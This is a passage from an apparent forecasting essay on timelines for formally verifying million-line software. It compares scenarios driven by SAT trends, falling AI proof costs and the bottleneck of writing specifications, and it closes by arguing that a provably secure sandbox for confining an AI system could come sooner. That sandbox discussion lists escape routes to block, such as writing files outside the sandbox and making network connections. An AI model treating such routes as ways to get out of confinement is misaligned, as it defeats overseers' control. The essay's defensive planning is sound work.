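| Specification sets the pace | proofs are free, and 20 specialists write the specification at the seL4 team's rate | late 2029 to 2042 |

The dates are for a first demonstration, so any delay in adoption must be added to them. The first two also depend heavily on the square law. If the price per line does not rise with program size, the proof would cost $4 million, which teams could afford today. An attempt to verify one connected program of 100,000 lines would show which assumption is more accurate.

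#### The older trend returns

In the first scenario, 2026 is a single jump, after which progress returns to its earlier pace. This is plausible because the records of the SAT and software verification competitions contain long stretches of slow improvement. Grace's doubling times for SAT solvers, five to fourteen years, would put the date between 2053 and 2101.

This is the least likely of the three. Progress in SAT solving slowed after preprocessing because researchers had already taken the largest gains from that one technique. AI proof writing depends on general-purpose models, which companies keep improving for many other reasons. For this to happen, proof writing would have to stop benefiting from those improvements almost immediately.

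#### AI proof writing sets the pace

The second scenario assumes that prices keep falling for another year and a half to two years. It requires 5.3 more halvings, compared with about three in the fall from $35 to $3–5. That is possible if models keep improving and agents learn to coordinate on larger proofs, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But the price covers mostly computing, so the scenario also assumes that the experts who guide the agents don't become the main cost.

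#### Specification sets the pace

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has already moved from proofs to specifications and models. Writing seL4's specifications took about half a person-year, or 2.7 person-years with the design and the code. If effort grows in proportion to code size, a million lines would take 57 person-years for the specifications alone, or 310 with the design and the code. Twenty specialists would need about three years for the former and more than 15 for the latter. At seL4's labour rate, the work would cost between $8 million and $43 million, even if the proofs cost nothing.

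These figures assume no help from AI. If AI made the specialists three times faster, the range would run from late 2027 to early 2032. No one has measured the actual speedup, and it is the most important number missing from the forecast.

The seL4 rate could be too optimistic for old software, because seL4's developers knew what their kernel was meant to do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that the real requirements of existing programs are often scattered across decades of emails and bug reports, and that even the operators may not know them all. An AI agent would need access to these requirements before it could formalise them.

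In a reply to that essay, the verification researcher Adam Chlipala argues that this problem won't matter much in the long term. His example is the control software of an old nuclear power plant. Engineers might struggle to reconstruct what one component should do, but a sufficiently capable AI could redesign the whole plant, and it is easier to state that the plant should produce electricity safely. This may be right for the 2040s, but it offers little help before 2030 because people would still have to build the new plant.

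Another commenter's example, a secure sandbox (a closed area for running untrusted programs), could matter sooner. Nobody may be able to write a full specification of Linux, but the sandbox requirement fits in one sentence: no program inside can write to a file outside. Engineers could patch Linux until they can prove that statement, without specifying everything else the system does. They would still need an accurate model of the machine, and the sandbox must also block other routes out, such as network connections. But a list of forbidden routes is much shorter than a full specification of a million lines, so the third scenario's delay would be smallest for software that only confines an AI system.
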